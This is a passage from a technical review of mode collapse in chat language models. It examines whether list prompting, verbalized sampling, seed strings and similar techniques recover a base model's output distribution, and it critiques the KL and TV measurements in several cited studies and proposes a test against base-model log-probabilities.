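Across all targets, the largest error for a whole distribution was 0.05, and the smallest for single draws was 0.11. Some corrections had inconsistent effects. The warning about mode collapse reduced the error on the 70/30 choice from 0.30 to 0.125, but raised it on a two-peaked target from 0.60 to 0.78.

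The remaining error in the JSON condition may come entirely from the software's random draws. With perfect probabilities, 200 draws would still differ from an even five-way split by about 0.06 on average, which is more than the measured error of 0.045.

Five other chat models showed the same gap. With direct prompting, their mean TV ranged from 0.29 for GPT-5.4 to 0.47 for Llama 3.3 70B. When prompted for lists of 20, no model missed any target by more than 0.05.

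However, the prompts stated all five targets, so to describe a 70/30 choice, the model only has to repeat "0.7" and "0.3" from the request. This shows that it processed the instruction correctly, but not that it can report frequencies it learned in pretraining. Another test also shows that the model processed the instruction correctly. When Jang and colleagues swapped the two probabilities, GPT-4o switched from always answering A to always answering B.

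### When the prompt doesn't give the answer

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) ran a harder test in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. They asked chat models how a group, such as Democrats or the residents of a country, would answer a multiple-choice question, without telling them the real distribution of answers. The questions came from two collections of opinion surveys and a new survey about which books people would like to read.

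Each model expressed its answer in up to three ways: a percentage for every option, a sequence of 30 simulated answers, and, for some models, the probabilities of the answer tokens. Those probabilities determine what repeated direct calls would return. The table gives the mean TV from the human answers.

| Model | Written percentages | Sequence of 30 | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not reported |
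| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Anthropic Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not reported |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Giving every option an equal share would score 0.363. The written percentages beat that for every model, so they contain information about the groups. The token probabilities did worse than equal shares in all three models.

Meister and colleagues classify the 30-answer sequence as sampling, while Jang and colleagues classify a list as description, but their results are compatible. In both experiments, the largest improvement comes from putting many answers, or the whole distribution, into one reply. Part of the smaller difference between percentages and sequences may be due to chance, since even 30 draws from the human distribution itself would differ from it by 0.115 on average.

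These averages include prompts that gave the models the group's real answers to five similar questions as well as its name. The models' pretraining data may also have included published survey results.

### Every request has its own most likely reply

The simplest explanation for the gap, and the one behind Zhang and colleagues' three claims, is that a collapsed model gives its most likely reply, and that reply is different when the prompt asks for a list instead of one answer. The model still collapses, but now to its most likely list.

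If that is right, a list of one item should fail as badly as a direct request, and repeated lists should look alike. Jang and colleagues tested the first prediction by varying the list's length and collecting 40 lists from GPT-4o for each length and target. The table shows the total variation (TV) distance from the target.

| Target | 1 item | 2 items | 5 items | 10 items | 20 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
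| Even choice, 1 to 5 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Fair coin | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 70/30 choice | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 50/20/10/10/10 choice | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

One-item lists failed on every target. With longer lists, the error fell about as fast as the number of places allowed. For a target of 50%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 10%, a single list of five can get no closer than a total variation distance of 0.20, which is the measured value. A list of ten can match the target exactly by including the answers five, two, one, one and one times, and the error dropped to 0.01. The model seems to arrange answers in the right proportions rather than draw them at random.

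The order of the items supports the same conclusion. It agreed almost perfectly across ten separate lists of 20, with a rank correlation of at least 0.966 on every target. Coin flips tended to alternate between heads and tails, while answers to the uneven five-way choice came in runs, and independent draws would show neither tendency.

Complete collapse, where the model always writes the same list, is a useful simplification for long lists but describes short ones poorly. If every two-item list had contained the same two numbers, the TV on the even five-way choice would have been at least 0.60. The measured TV was 0.24, which is possible only if at least four of the five numbers appeared somewhere in the 40 lists.

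The same explanation covers personas and varied wording. Each version of the prompt has its own most likely answer, so mixing versions spreads the answers out even if each version alone nearly always produces the same one. It also explains why changing whitespace and punctuation fails, since those changes presumably leave the most likely answer the same. But the resulting frequencies may not be right, because they depend on which versions the user mixes.

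### What survives in the weights

Jang and colleagues propose that post-training damages a model's ability to turn its information into single answers more than it damages the information itself. If so, the model should describe a distribution about as accurately after post-training as before, but sample from it less accurately.

Llama 3.1 8B behaved this way. Averaged over the five targets, the TV of lists of 20 fell from 0.08 in the base model to 0.06 in the chat model, while the TV of single draws rose from 0.19 to 0.34. The two models had different prompt formats, but that can't easily explain why the lists improved and the single draws got worse.

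Meister and colleagues' token probabilities add some evidence from unstated distributions. Rescaling them with a temperature reduced GPT-4's TV from 0.550 to 0.273, about the same as for its 30-answer sequences, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 0.455 to 0.296. Temperature can't change which option is most likely, so these models' probabilities must already have contained much of the right pattern but been too concentrated, as sharpening would make them. Llama 3 70B improved only from 0.495 to 0.469. A very high temperature would have made its options almost equally likely and brought its TV to 0.363, so Llama's result may partly reflect the choice of temperature.

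Across 100 Pew survey questions, the errors in GPT-4o's descriptions were almost uncorrelated with the errors in its persona answers (correlation 0.008). If missing information caused both, the same questions should have produced large errors in both.

The information a model gets from pretraining includes both facts about distributions, such as the results of a poll, and habits, such as a tendency to produce 7 when the text calls for a random number. A chat model could write accurate percentages from the facts even if the habits were gone. If asked how often each integer from 0 to 10 should come up in a random draw, it would probably write equal shares, which would not match the Llama base models because they favour 7. The describe-sample gap is therefore good evidence that facts survive, but much weaker evidence that a prompt can recover the base model's own frequencies.

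### The first words of a reply

Where in a reply does the narrowing occur? Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with the branching factor, the effective number of tokens a model is choosing among at each step. If H is the entropy of complete replies to a prompt and N is their length in tokens, the branching factor is

B = exp( H / N )

A model that chose evenly among four tokens at every step would have a branching factor of 4, and one that always wrote the same text would have a branching factor of 1. Small differences compound with length, so over ten tokens a branching factor of 1.2 corresponds to about six equally likely replies (1.2¹⁰), while 2.4 corresponds to about 6,300.

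Yang and colleagues estimated the branching factor from 50 replies per prompt at a temperature of 1, on tasks that included exam questions, news writing and stories. They mainly used Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, and sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability at each step. The chat models' branching factor was typically two to five times lower than the base models'. At the start of the reply it could be ten times lower, at 1.2 compared with 12. In most cases, the branching factor fell further as the text went on, in both base and chat models.

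They suggest that post-training mostly steers replies towards stock openings, such as "Sure", which lead into narrow paths that the base model already contained. To test this, they gave base models a short opening in a chat model's style, and the branching factor dropped quickly. The metaphor experiment in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, where some prompts to base models also opened with "Sure!", is consistent with this.

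If stock openings lead to a narrow range of continuations, a different opening should lead to others. Figures in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026), a doctoral dissertation that includes this work, show that the branching factor jumps when random tokens replace the first part of a reply, then falls again as the model continues from its own words. This happens in both base and chat models, so the gradual decline seems to be a general feature of generating text, while post-training affects how low the branching factor starts and how steeply it falls. A changed opening may therefore have only a temporary effect. Random tokens are also an extreme change, and high uncertainty after them doesn't mean that the continuations are useful.

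This explanation applies best to removing the chat template. Yun and colleagues found that even the plain words "user" and "assistant" reduced variety, which would be expected if those words cue a stock opening. The explanation is less useful for a choice between A and B, where the first token is already the answer.

It doesn't explain lists either, because the branching factor measures uncertainty about the next token, not variety within a reply. A model that always wrote the same list of all 50 states would have a branching factor of 1 and perfect coverage.

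### Randomness that builds up in writing

A model with a low branching factor can still produce many different texts if they are long. At a branching factor of 1.2, a 200-token reply has about 36 nats of entropy, far more than the 0.7 nats needed for a fair coin flip. Seed-string prompting depends on entropy accumulating over many tokens.

Yang and colleagues' results on reasoning seem to contradict this, because they found that long reasoning made final answers more stable. An identity from information theory shows how both can be true. For an answer a and the reasoning r written before it,

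H(a) = I(a; r) + H(a | r)

The mutual information I(a; r) measures how much the answer depends on which reasoning the model writes. H(a | r) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains when the reasoning is known. In a collapsed model, H(a | r) is close to zero, so nearly all variation in the answer has to come from differences in the reasoning, which I(a; r) measures.

When a model solves an arithmetic problem, different wordings of the solution lead to the same number, so the mutual information I(a; r) is small however long the text is. With a seed string, changing one character can change the remainder and therefore the answer. A 70/30 choice has an entropy of 0.61 nats, and six characters with a branching factor of 4 supply 8.3 nats, which is ample if the calculation uses them evenly. This is why asking GPT-4o only to reason didn't fix its biased coin in Misaki and Akiba's experiments,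 while asking it to reason from a string did.

On exam questions, reasoning models had a lower branching factor than ordinary chat models at every length Yang compared, including at the earliest positions. Length is therefore not the whole reason for stable answers.

In the ten-prompt experiment, one prompt told GPT-4o to reason through steps silently and reply with only the result, so the model wrote no text in which randomness could build up. Its error on the fair coin still fell from 0.475 to 0.11, so the new wording must have changed the token probabilities themselves. The same wording left the error on the 70/30 choice at 0.30.

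### Which explanation fits which technique

No single explanation covers every prompt, and several can apply to the same prompt. The table pairs each technique with the explanation that fits it best and an experiment that could disprove the pairing.

| Technique | Best-fitting explanation | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| List prompting | The most likely list contains several answers | Keep only the first item of every list. Answers should collapse again. |
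| Verbalized sampling | The same, plus information about frequencies that survives in the weights | Use questions where the base model's habits differ from the facts, and compare the written numbers with base-model samples. |
| Personas and varied wording | Each version of the prompt has a different most likely answer | Repeat each version many times. Answers should vary between versions much more than within one. |
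| Seed strings | Randomness builds up over the string and a calculation carries it to the answer | Replace the string halfway through a reply. The answer should change as the calculation requires. |
| Removing the chat template | The reply starts with different words | Force the same opening words with and without the template. The difference in variety should shrink. |

Some of these tests have been partly done. GPT-4o's lists have nearly the same order, which suggests that their first items would vary little, and its persona answers rarely changed when Jang and colleagues repeated the same prompt. The test of verbalized sampling matters most for recovering a base distribution, and it requires both a base model and its chat version.

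Few-shot examples don't fit neatly into the table, because they change the most likely reply and also give the model evidence about frequencies.

### How far prompting gets without training

If the fault lies in the probabilities of single answers, the direct remedy is to train those probabilities. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) compared this remedy with prompting on a small chat model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. For five of six distribution families, the model correctly named the family and its parameters for at least 90% of the targets, but it still sampled poorly. When the prompt described a coin that lands on heads 0.5% of the time, the model gave heads a probability of 68%.

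The main test used 100 targets from five families, such as the highest of several dice, that appeared in no training data. Arabi and colleagues report excess TV, which is the measured TV minus what a perfect random generator would score with the same number of draws. A score of 0 is ideal, and the untrained model's median was 0.589.

| Method | Median excess TV | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|
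| Ruling out invalid answers | 0.600 | −2% |
| Random string at the start of the prompt | 0.546 | 7% |
| Verbalized sampling, best case | 0.518 | 12% |
| One temperature for all targets | 0.514 | 13% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 19% |
| Training | 0.376 | 36% |

The 19% comes from choosing a separate temperature for each target with knowledge of the right answer, so an ordinary user couldn't achieve it. The best prompt removed 12%, and only after the researchers pooled ten verbalized lists per target. With one list per target, most replies were unusable. Under the original prompt, the model produced lists in which every probability was zero for 46 of the 100 targets.

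Even the usable lists had a median total variation distance of 0.71. This small model could name a distribution but could not work out the probability of each outcome, which is harder. Verbalized sampling could therefore gain little from the difference between how well the model describes a distribution and how well it samples from one.

The random-string result is also little evidence for or against seed-string prompting, because the prompt included no instruction to calculate an answer from the string. A constant string worked just as well (0.542).

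#### A reward that depends on the other draws

Instead of scoring each answer separately, Arabi and colleagues reward it for being too rare among the model's other draws. They use GRPO, which samples a group of replies to each prompt, here 64. If draw i produces outcome xᵢ, its reward is

Aᵢ = 2 ( q(xᵢ) − p̂₋ᵢ(xᵢ) )

where q is the target probability and p̂₋ᵢ is the share of the *other* draws with the same outcome.

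In a small example from the paper, the target is 50% a, 30% b and 20% c, and six draws give a, a, a, b, c and one invalid reply. For each a, two of the other five draws are also a, so the reward is 2 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.2. The reward is 2 × (0.3 − 0) = 0.6 for b, 0.4 for c and 0 for the invalid reply. GRPO then subtracts the group's average of about 0.27, so training makes b and c more likely and a and the invalid reply less likely.

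Leaving draw i out of its own count matters because including it would push the model towards fewer outcomes. Before GRPO subtracts the average, the expected update follows the gradient that reduces

Σ ( π(x) − q(x) )²

where π is the model's distribution over outcomes. This sum is zero only when the model matches the target. Subtracting the average adds a small pull towards concentration, which shrinks as the group grows.

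GRPO learns from score differences within a group, so a simpler reward that gave the whole group one score for matching the target would provide no learning signal. Scoring four subgroups of draws separately allows such differences, but it didn't reduce the median error on the main training targets.

#### What the training achieved

Training removed 79% of the excess TV on the training targets and 67% on new parameters for the same families. Both figures exclude the Zipf family, which has many rare outcomes. Training removed 36% on the unseen families. A main run took about an hour on one GPU and left scores on general knowledge and instruction-following benchmarks almost unchanged.

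The pooled error reduction on new families overstates how well the model learned to follow a stated distribution, because some of it comes from habits that happen to suit certain targets. Training on a single target, a geometric distribution with one fixed parameter, removed 33% of the error on the unseen families when the training and test prompts used the same format. Most of that gain came from two of the five families, including one whose shape resembles the training target, and two other families got worse. Training on five families in that format improved all five unseen ones but removed only 24% of the error overall.

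Results were stronger on opinion questions and draws from an urn, where the prompt listed at most six options and gave a probability for each. Training removed 80% to 92% of the error on new prompts of these two kinds, and 61% to 72% on a book-preference task that the model hadn't trained on. This version lowered the general knowledge score by 2.1 percentage points.

#### Would the result hold for large models?

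Arabi and colleagues trained only the 1.5-billion-parameter model and limit their conclusion about verbalized sampling to that size. Four chat models they did not train, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, sampled slightly worse than the small one, at 0.63 to 0.72, so a modest increase in size doesn't solve the problem.

The figures for prompting probably don't extend to much larger models. GPT-4o wrote accurate probabilities for all five of Jang and colleagues' targets, and software could then sample from them with almost no error. Those targets were easier, with two to five options and every probability stated. But verbalized sampling can help a model that writes a usable distribution far more than one that fills its list with zeros.

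Training could still help large models with single draws, where GPT-5.4's mean TV was 0.29 under direct prompting. The reward formula doesn't depend on model size, but a method that works on a small model may have different side effects on a large one, which has usually had much longer post-training.

The reward also requires a target probability for every outcome, and nobody can list those for jokes or stories. Arabi and colleagues suggest replacing exact matches with a measure of similarity between texts, so that a set of example responses could serve as the target. Those examples could in principle be samples from a base model.

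## How closely the results match the base model

Few experiments use samples from a base model as a target for training or as a standard for evaluating prompts. Most compare the outputs with some other reference distribution, and only some of those comparisons are relevant to base-model recovery.

| Reference distribution | Main experiments | Bearing on base-model recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Base-model samples | Poems at each stage of Tulu 3, counts of valid answers, random integers | Direct, but most of them compare only spread |
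| Frequencies in pretraining text | US states, 40 open questions | Indirect, because the corpus stands in for the model |
| A stated target | Coins, dice, weighted choices | None |
| Human answers | Opinion surveys, donations | None, unless the base model happens to resemble those people |

This section excludes comparisons with stated targets because base models miss those targets too, by a mean total variation distance (TV) of about 0.20 in Jang and colleagues' tests.

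Comparing models with human answers tests how well they can describe people. *BehaviorBench* (2026) makes this comparison on nine behavioural-science tasks, and most general-purpose models came closer to the human distributions when they wrote out the whole distribution than when they answered repeatedly as individuals. On 100 survey questions, Jang and colleagues found no significant difference between verbalized sampling and their own prompt, which asks for a description of public opinion. Neither result involves a base model, whose answers might have been quite different from the public's.

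The three closest tests of base-model recovery all come from Zhang and colleagues.

### US states

Zhang and colleagues counted how often each US state is named in RedPajama, which contains roughly 900 million web documents. They asked GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet to name a state, requesting every possible answer with its probability "relative to the full distribution". They averaged these probabilities over ten replies. For comparison, they also collected plain lists and 500 direct answers. The table gives the KL divergence between each result and two references.

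| Model | Reference | Direct prompting | List | Written probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | RedPajama | 16.160 | 0.438 | 0.122 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Equal shares | 0.892 | 0.000 | 0.412 |
| GPT-4.1 | RedPajama | 14.886 | 0.438 | 0.132 |
| GPT-4.1 | Equal shares | 0.514 | 0.000 | 0.352 |

Any method that gives every state the same share scores 0.438. The written probabilities reduced this baseline score by 72% for Claude and 70% for GPT-4.1, which is a substantial improvement.

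The drop from 16.160 to 0.122 means less, though it looks far more dramatic. If the divergence ran from the answers to the corpus, a value near 15 would require the models' favourite states to make up about one in three million corpus mentions or fewer, which can't be true of California. The divergence must therefore run from the corpus to the answers, where a single state missing from the answers makes it infinite. Software usually avoids this by replacing each zero with a tiny number, and the choice of that number largely determines the result. If the missing states account for half of all corpus mentions, using 10⁻¹⁰ instead of 10⁻⁶ adds 4.6 to the divergence. The low scores for direct prompting against equal shares were apparently calculated differently, since the same missing states should have made those large too.

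Even 0.122 leaves room for error. Pinsker's inequality says that

TV ≤ √( KL / 2 )

so a KL of 0.122 guarantees only that the TV is below about 0.25. Up to a quarter of the probability could still be on the wrong states.

Averaging ten replies also improves the score, because the KL divergence from a reference to an average of distributions is at most the average of the separate divergences. The averaged score applies to a user who makes a new call for every draw, since those draws follow the averaged distribution. A user who draws repeatedly from one reply should expect a worse match.

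A more serious problem is that corpus counts differ from a model's conditional probabilities. The count for a state includes every mention of its name in any context, whereas a base model's answer depends on the passage it is completing. "Washington" is also a city and a president, and "Georgia" is also a country. Suppose "Washington" makes up 6% of the counted names, but two thirds of those mentions refer to the capital or the president. A base model completing a geography quiz might give the state a probability of 2%. A chat model that wrote 2% would then match the base model but be penalized for differing from the corpus count.

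RedPajama is also a stand-in for the training data of two commercial models, whose developers haven't published it. The written numbers could resemble the corpus for reasons unrelated to the base model's tendencies. Populous states come up more often in text, so a model that wrote down rough population shares would probably score well. Comparing the written numbers with population figures would help separate these explanations.

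Zhang and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept on a simple task. It shows that two chat models can write an uneven distribution that resembles the frequencies of state names on the web. It doesn't show how often either base model would have named each state.

### Forty open questions

The second test is broader but makes less use of the written probabilities. Zhang and colleagues took ten questions from CoverageQA and wrote 30 more in the same style, such as requests for a European country or a chemical element. Each question has at least 20 valid answers. They collected 100 answers per question from each of eight models, with 20 answers per call for list prompts and verbalized sampling. They then compared how often each answer appeared with its frequency in RedPajama.

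| Prompt | Mean KL from RedPajama |
|---|---|
| Direct | 14.43 |
| Direct with chain of thought | 14.33 |
| One answer per turn | 5.38 |
| List | 4.27 |
| Verbalized sampling | 3.50 |
| Verbalized sampling with chain of thought | 3.23 |
| Multi-turn verbalized sampling | 3.22 |

These numbers are much larger than the 0.122 for US states, probably because answers are missing. In the states test, the models listed every state, but here 100 answers from verbalized sampling covered only about two thirds of the valid ones on average. In Claude 4 Sonnet's results, the divergence closely follows coverage.

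| Claude 4 Sonnet's prompt | Valid answers found | KL from RedPajama |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5% | 15.85 |
| One answer per turn | 20% | 10.78 |
| List | 60% | 4.01 |
| Verbalized sampling | 61% | 3.63 |
| Multi-turn verbalized sampling | 80% | 2.11 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro found almost the same share of valid answers with the list prompt (67%) as with the verbalized-sampling prompt (66%), and the divergences were also close, at 3.57 and 3.53.

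A small difference in coverage could account for most of the average gap of 0.77 between lists and verbalized sampling. Suppose the software replaces zeros with 10⁻¹⁰, and a method finds one more answer that makes up 3% of the corpus mentions. If that answer appears once in 100, its share rises from 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.01, and the KL falls by

0.03 × ln( 0.01 / 10⁻¹⁰ ) ≈ 0.55

The two methods differ in coverage by about three percentage points on average, which is equivalent to one more answer on a question with 30 valid answers. Zhang and colleagues report that verbalized sampling's improvement over the baselines is statistically significant. But the improvement may come mostly from finding more answers, with little change in how well their frequencies match.

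The 1/k ceiling also matters here, since 20 different answers per call would limit each answer to 5%. The published verbalized-sampling prompt doesn't require the "plausible responses" to differ, so repeats are possible. But chat models seldom repeat items within a list, so the ceiling probably applies in practice. If a question has exactly 20 valid answers, a list of 20 different valid answers includes each one once, which makes their frequencies equal regardless of the base model's distribution.

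Drawing answers according to their written probabilities could exceed this limit. Zhang and colleagues instead counted every listed answer equally, so the test can't show whether the written probabilities are accurate. The standard version of verbalized sampling gave similar results on these questions with all seven definitions of the probability field. Since the scoring didn't use the probabilities, the definitions could affect the results only by changing which answers the models listed.

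### Diversity across the stages of Tulu 3

Of the three tests, only the third uses a base model. With direct prompting, the Tulu 3 poems scored 10.8% for differences in meaning after DPO, which is 23.8% of the base model's 45.4%. With verbalized sampling, they scored about 30.3%, which is 66.8% of the base model's score.

The 66.8% includes the variety the chat model shows without verbalized sampling. Verbalized sampling regained about 19.5 of the 34.6 points lost by the end of DPO, or 56%.

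Verbalized sampling's score stayed near 30% at every post-training stage, while direct prompting's score halved between supervised fine-tuning and DPO. DPO apparently narrowed the range of poems the model writes when asked for one much more than the range it writes when asked for several together. The loss that remained with verbalized sampling was already there after supervised fine-tuning.

A similar diversity score doesn't imply a similar distribution. Suppose a base model writes poems about love, war and the sea with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a chat model does so with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The two distributions have the same entropy. Two random poems are on different subjects with probability

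1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54

in both cases. If any two subjects are equally far apart, and poems on one subject count as identical, a score based on average distance can't distinguish the models. Yet the TV between them is 0.5, so half the probability would have to move. A chat model that wrote only about three entirely different subjects could also get the same score, with a TV of 1.

The base model's score isn't an ideal target either. A base model may drift from a poem into a comment thread or a list of titles, which increases the average distance between its outputs. A prompt that recovered all the variety in its poems and none of its digressions could still score below 45.4%. Liu and colleagues make the related criticism that scores based on similarity in meaning ignore the quality of the answers.

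Liu and colleagues' own measure, based on the total quality of the distinct answers, fixes this problem but penalizes fidelity to the base model. If a base model gives one answer 70% of the time, a faithful sample of 50 contains about 35 copies of it. Only one of those copies counts toward the score, so a list of 50 different answers of similar quality scores far higher.

A closer match on one feature of a distribution can also leave others almost unchanged. In the simulated donation dialogues, the share of distinct words was 0.178 with direct prompting, 0.269 with the version of verbalized sampling that did better on this measure, and 0.419 in the human conversations. The reading level rose slightly, from grade 5.1 to 5.2, moving away from the human level of 3.6.

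Zhang and colleagues also report using a temperature of 0.7 in all their main experiments. This sharpens the probabilities before sampling, so an 80/20 choice between two tokens becomes 88/12. Part of the collapse under direct prompting therefore comes from the temperature setting. If they sampled the base model at the same temperature, its score understates its variety at a temperature of 1.

### Written probabilities and token probabilities

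If verbalized sampling recovers the base distribution, the probabilities a chat model writes should match those its base model assigns. Most research instead compares written probabilities with token probabilities from the same model. Huang and colleagues cite Hu and Levy's (2023) argument that reading probabilities from the logits is more faithful than asking a model to report them. They used written probabilities anyway because they wanted to know whether the numbers were reproducible, not whether they were accurate.

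Later tests also found that the two can differ greatly. Examples include Arabi and colleagues' biased coin and GPT-4's answers to Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto's survey questions.

For a collapsed model, close agreement between the probabilities it writes and the frequencies of its direct answers would be a failure. A chat model that names California in 87% of direct calls would have to give California a probability of 0.87, and sampling from those probabilities would reproduce the collapse.

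A gap between the probabilities a chat model writes out and its token probabilities shows only that the written numbers don't describe the chat model's own answers. The numbers might reflect the base model's output distribution, facts about the world such as populations or published polls, or a plausible-looking series of declining round numbers that the model would write for almost any question. All three would look more varied than direct prompting, but only the first would recover the base distribution.

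### Are the numbers stable?

A written distribution is more useful if the model writes roughly the same one each time. To test this, Huang and colleagues asked nine open models for probabilities over fixed sets of options, mainly 300 US airports, and ran each prompt up to 20 times at a temperature of 0.2. The most likely options settled quickly, and most of the remaining variation was among the rare ones.

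The table shows how many destinations received a nonzero probability from Llama models for trips from Indianapolis.

| Model size | First reply | Twenty replies combined |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 29 | 100 |
| 70 billion | 19 | 32 |
| 405 billion | 30 | 54 |

In its first reply, the 70-billion-parameter model left out 281 of the 300 airports, giving them a probability of zero. A base model gives every airport some probability, however small. The reply's distance from the base distribution is therefore at least the total probability that the base model gives to the airports left out. Combining replies helps, but 20 replies together still left out 268 airports.

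Huang and colleagues report that their findings held when they paraphrased the prompts and shuffled the options. This supports the pattern that leading options are stable and rare ones vary, but individual airports may still have received different probabilities under different wordings. The shifts they found after changing the traveller, context or season don't measure sensitivity to wording, because those changes alter the question.

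Stable numbers can also be wrong. Llama models of different sizes each gave consistent answers but disagreed with one another, and any two sizes gave the same top five destinations in fewer than 13% of cases. Models in one family usually learn from similar text, so if their numbers matched the frequencies in that text, they should mostly agree. But a small model may learn those frequencies less accurately than a large one, so each model's numbers could still match its own base model. Checking this would require the base model's probabilities at each size.

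### A decisive test

A short literature search in October 2026 turned up no study that compares a chat model's written probabilities with the log-probabilities of its own base version. The experiment is feasible with any open model family that includes both versions:

1. Choose questions with a complete list of valid answers, and favour those where the base model's habits differ from both the facts and equal shares. Random integers from 0 to 10 would work for Llama 3.1, because the base model favours 7.
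2. Write each question into several kinds of document, such as a quiz, a forum reply and a form.
3. Compute the base model's probability for every valid answer in each document.
4. Ask the chat version for every answer with its probability, using several wordings and a fresh call each time. Also collect direct answers and plain lists.
5. Draw from the replies twice, once with the written probabilities as weights and once uniformly, and measure each result's TV from the base model.

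Step 3 needs care because the base model may put most of its probability on text that doesn't answer the question. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, ran into this problem with a small Llama chat model and questions from the game show *Family Feud*. Jo computed the probability of each listed answer by multiplying its token probabilities. Before fine-tuning, these probabilities added up to almost zero. The formula therefore had almost no model probability to compare with the human answers, which capped the TV at 0.5 out of a possible 1, even for a completely mismatched model.

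The solution is to divide by the total for the valid answers:

p_base(a) = P(a | f(q)) / Σ P(b | f(q))

Here f(q) is the document that contains the question, and the sum runs over all valid answers b. Each answer's probability should include the probabilities of its common spellings. If California has a raw probability of 0.12 and all valid answers together have 0.40, California's normalized probability is 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.30.

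The total probability on the relevant answers before normalization is also worth reporting, because a distribution based on 40% of the model's probability is more trustworthy than one based on 0.1%. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) found that chat versions mostly put more probability on the relevant answers than base versions did. Without normalization, part of the measured difference between chat and base versions would reflect how often each gives a relevant answer.

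A recovery score could then express the result as a share of the lost ground:

R = 1 − TV(prompted, base) / TV(direct, base)

The table works through an invented example with three answers.

| Distribution | A | B | C | TV from base | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 100% |
| Direct prompting | 0.98 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.48 | 0% |
| Equal shares | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 65% |
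| Written probabilities | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 79% |

The written probabilities recover 79%, which is less impressive given that equal shares recover 65% with no information about the base model. Researchers could use other baselines to test the remaining explanations. They could replace the written numbers with a standard declining series, in the same order, to find out whether the exact values matter. They could compare the numbers with outside facts such as populations. They could also ask a chat model from another family for the same probabilities. If its numbers matched Llama's base model as well as those from Llama's own chat version did, the match would reflect common knowledge rather than access to a particular base model.

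How much the base model's answers vary across the documents in step 2 limits how close a match anyone can expect. If its answers to a question differ by a TV of 0.15 between a quiz and a form, a prompt that comes within 0.15 of the quiz answers is about as close as can be expected for that question.

When researchers score a method by counting draws, the sample size affects the result. With 50 equally likely answers, 500 draws from the true distribution would still have a TV of about 0.12 from it, and 5,000 draws would reduce that to 0.04. Researchers can avoid this error by using exact probabilities for the base model and, for weighted draws, by averaging the written distributions directly.

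Open-ended requests, such as asking for a joke, are harder to test because nobody can list every possible answer. A partial test would be to ask the chat model for five jokes with probabilities, then have the base model score each joke. If the chat model's stated probabilities reflect the base model, jokes with higher stated probabilities should tend to get higher base-model probabilities. The comparison would need to control for length, since longer jokes have lower probabilities. Measuring how often each joke appears would also require a way to recognize the same joke in different words. The classifier that Liu and colleagues used for judgments of this kind agreed with human labels 79% of the time on its original test set.

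### Which models researchers have tested

Zhang and colleagues' three tests used models from 2025 or earlier. The states test used GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet. The 40-question test added GPT-4.1 Mini, two Gemini 2.5 models, DeepSeek-R1, o3 and Qwen3-235B, and the diversity comparison used Tulu 3.

Jang and colleagues ran their main tests on GPT-4o. They made comparisons with base models only for Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B v0.3, Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2, all at 7 to 8 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues tested open models with up to 405 billion parameters, but their experiment included no base model for comparison.

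Outside researchers can't run the decisive test on the largest commercial models unless the developers provide access to the base versions. For those models, corpus frequencies are the nearest substitute, but using them has the same weaknesses as the states test. For open model families, the main constraint is computation. With Tulu 3 and OLMo-2, researchers could also repeat the test after each stage of post-training.
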